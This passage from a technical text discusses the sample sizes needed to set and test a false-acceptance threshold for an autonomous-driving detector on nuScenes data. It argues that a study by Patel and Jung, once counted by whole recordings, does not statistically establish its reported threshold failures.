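independent samples without a single wrong acceptance. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this is 299 samples to choose the threshold. Testing it in the new condition takes another 368, because the test allows only half the error probability in each direction. Frames from the same drive are not independent, so the proper unit is a whole recording. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 tests gave a definite result, and none of them showed a threshold failing. The failures in the table are therefore plausible but not statistically established.

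The limit in this study covers only wrong detections that the system accepts. Lowering the threshold removes more of them, but it also removes correct detections, so the vehicle may miss real cars. Patel and Jung call for a second limit on missed objects, tested separately in each condition.
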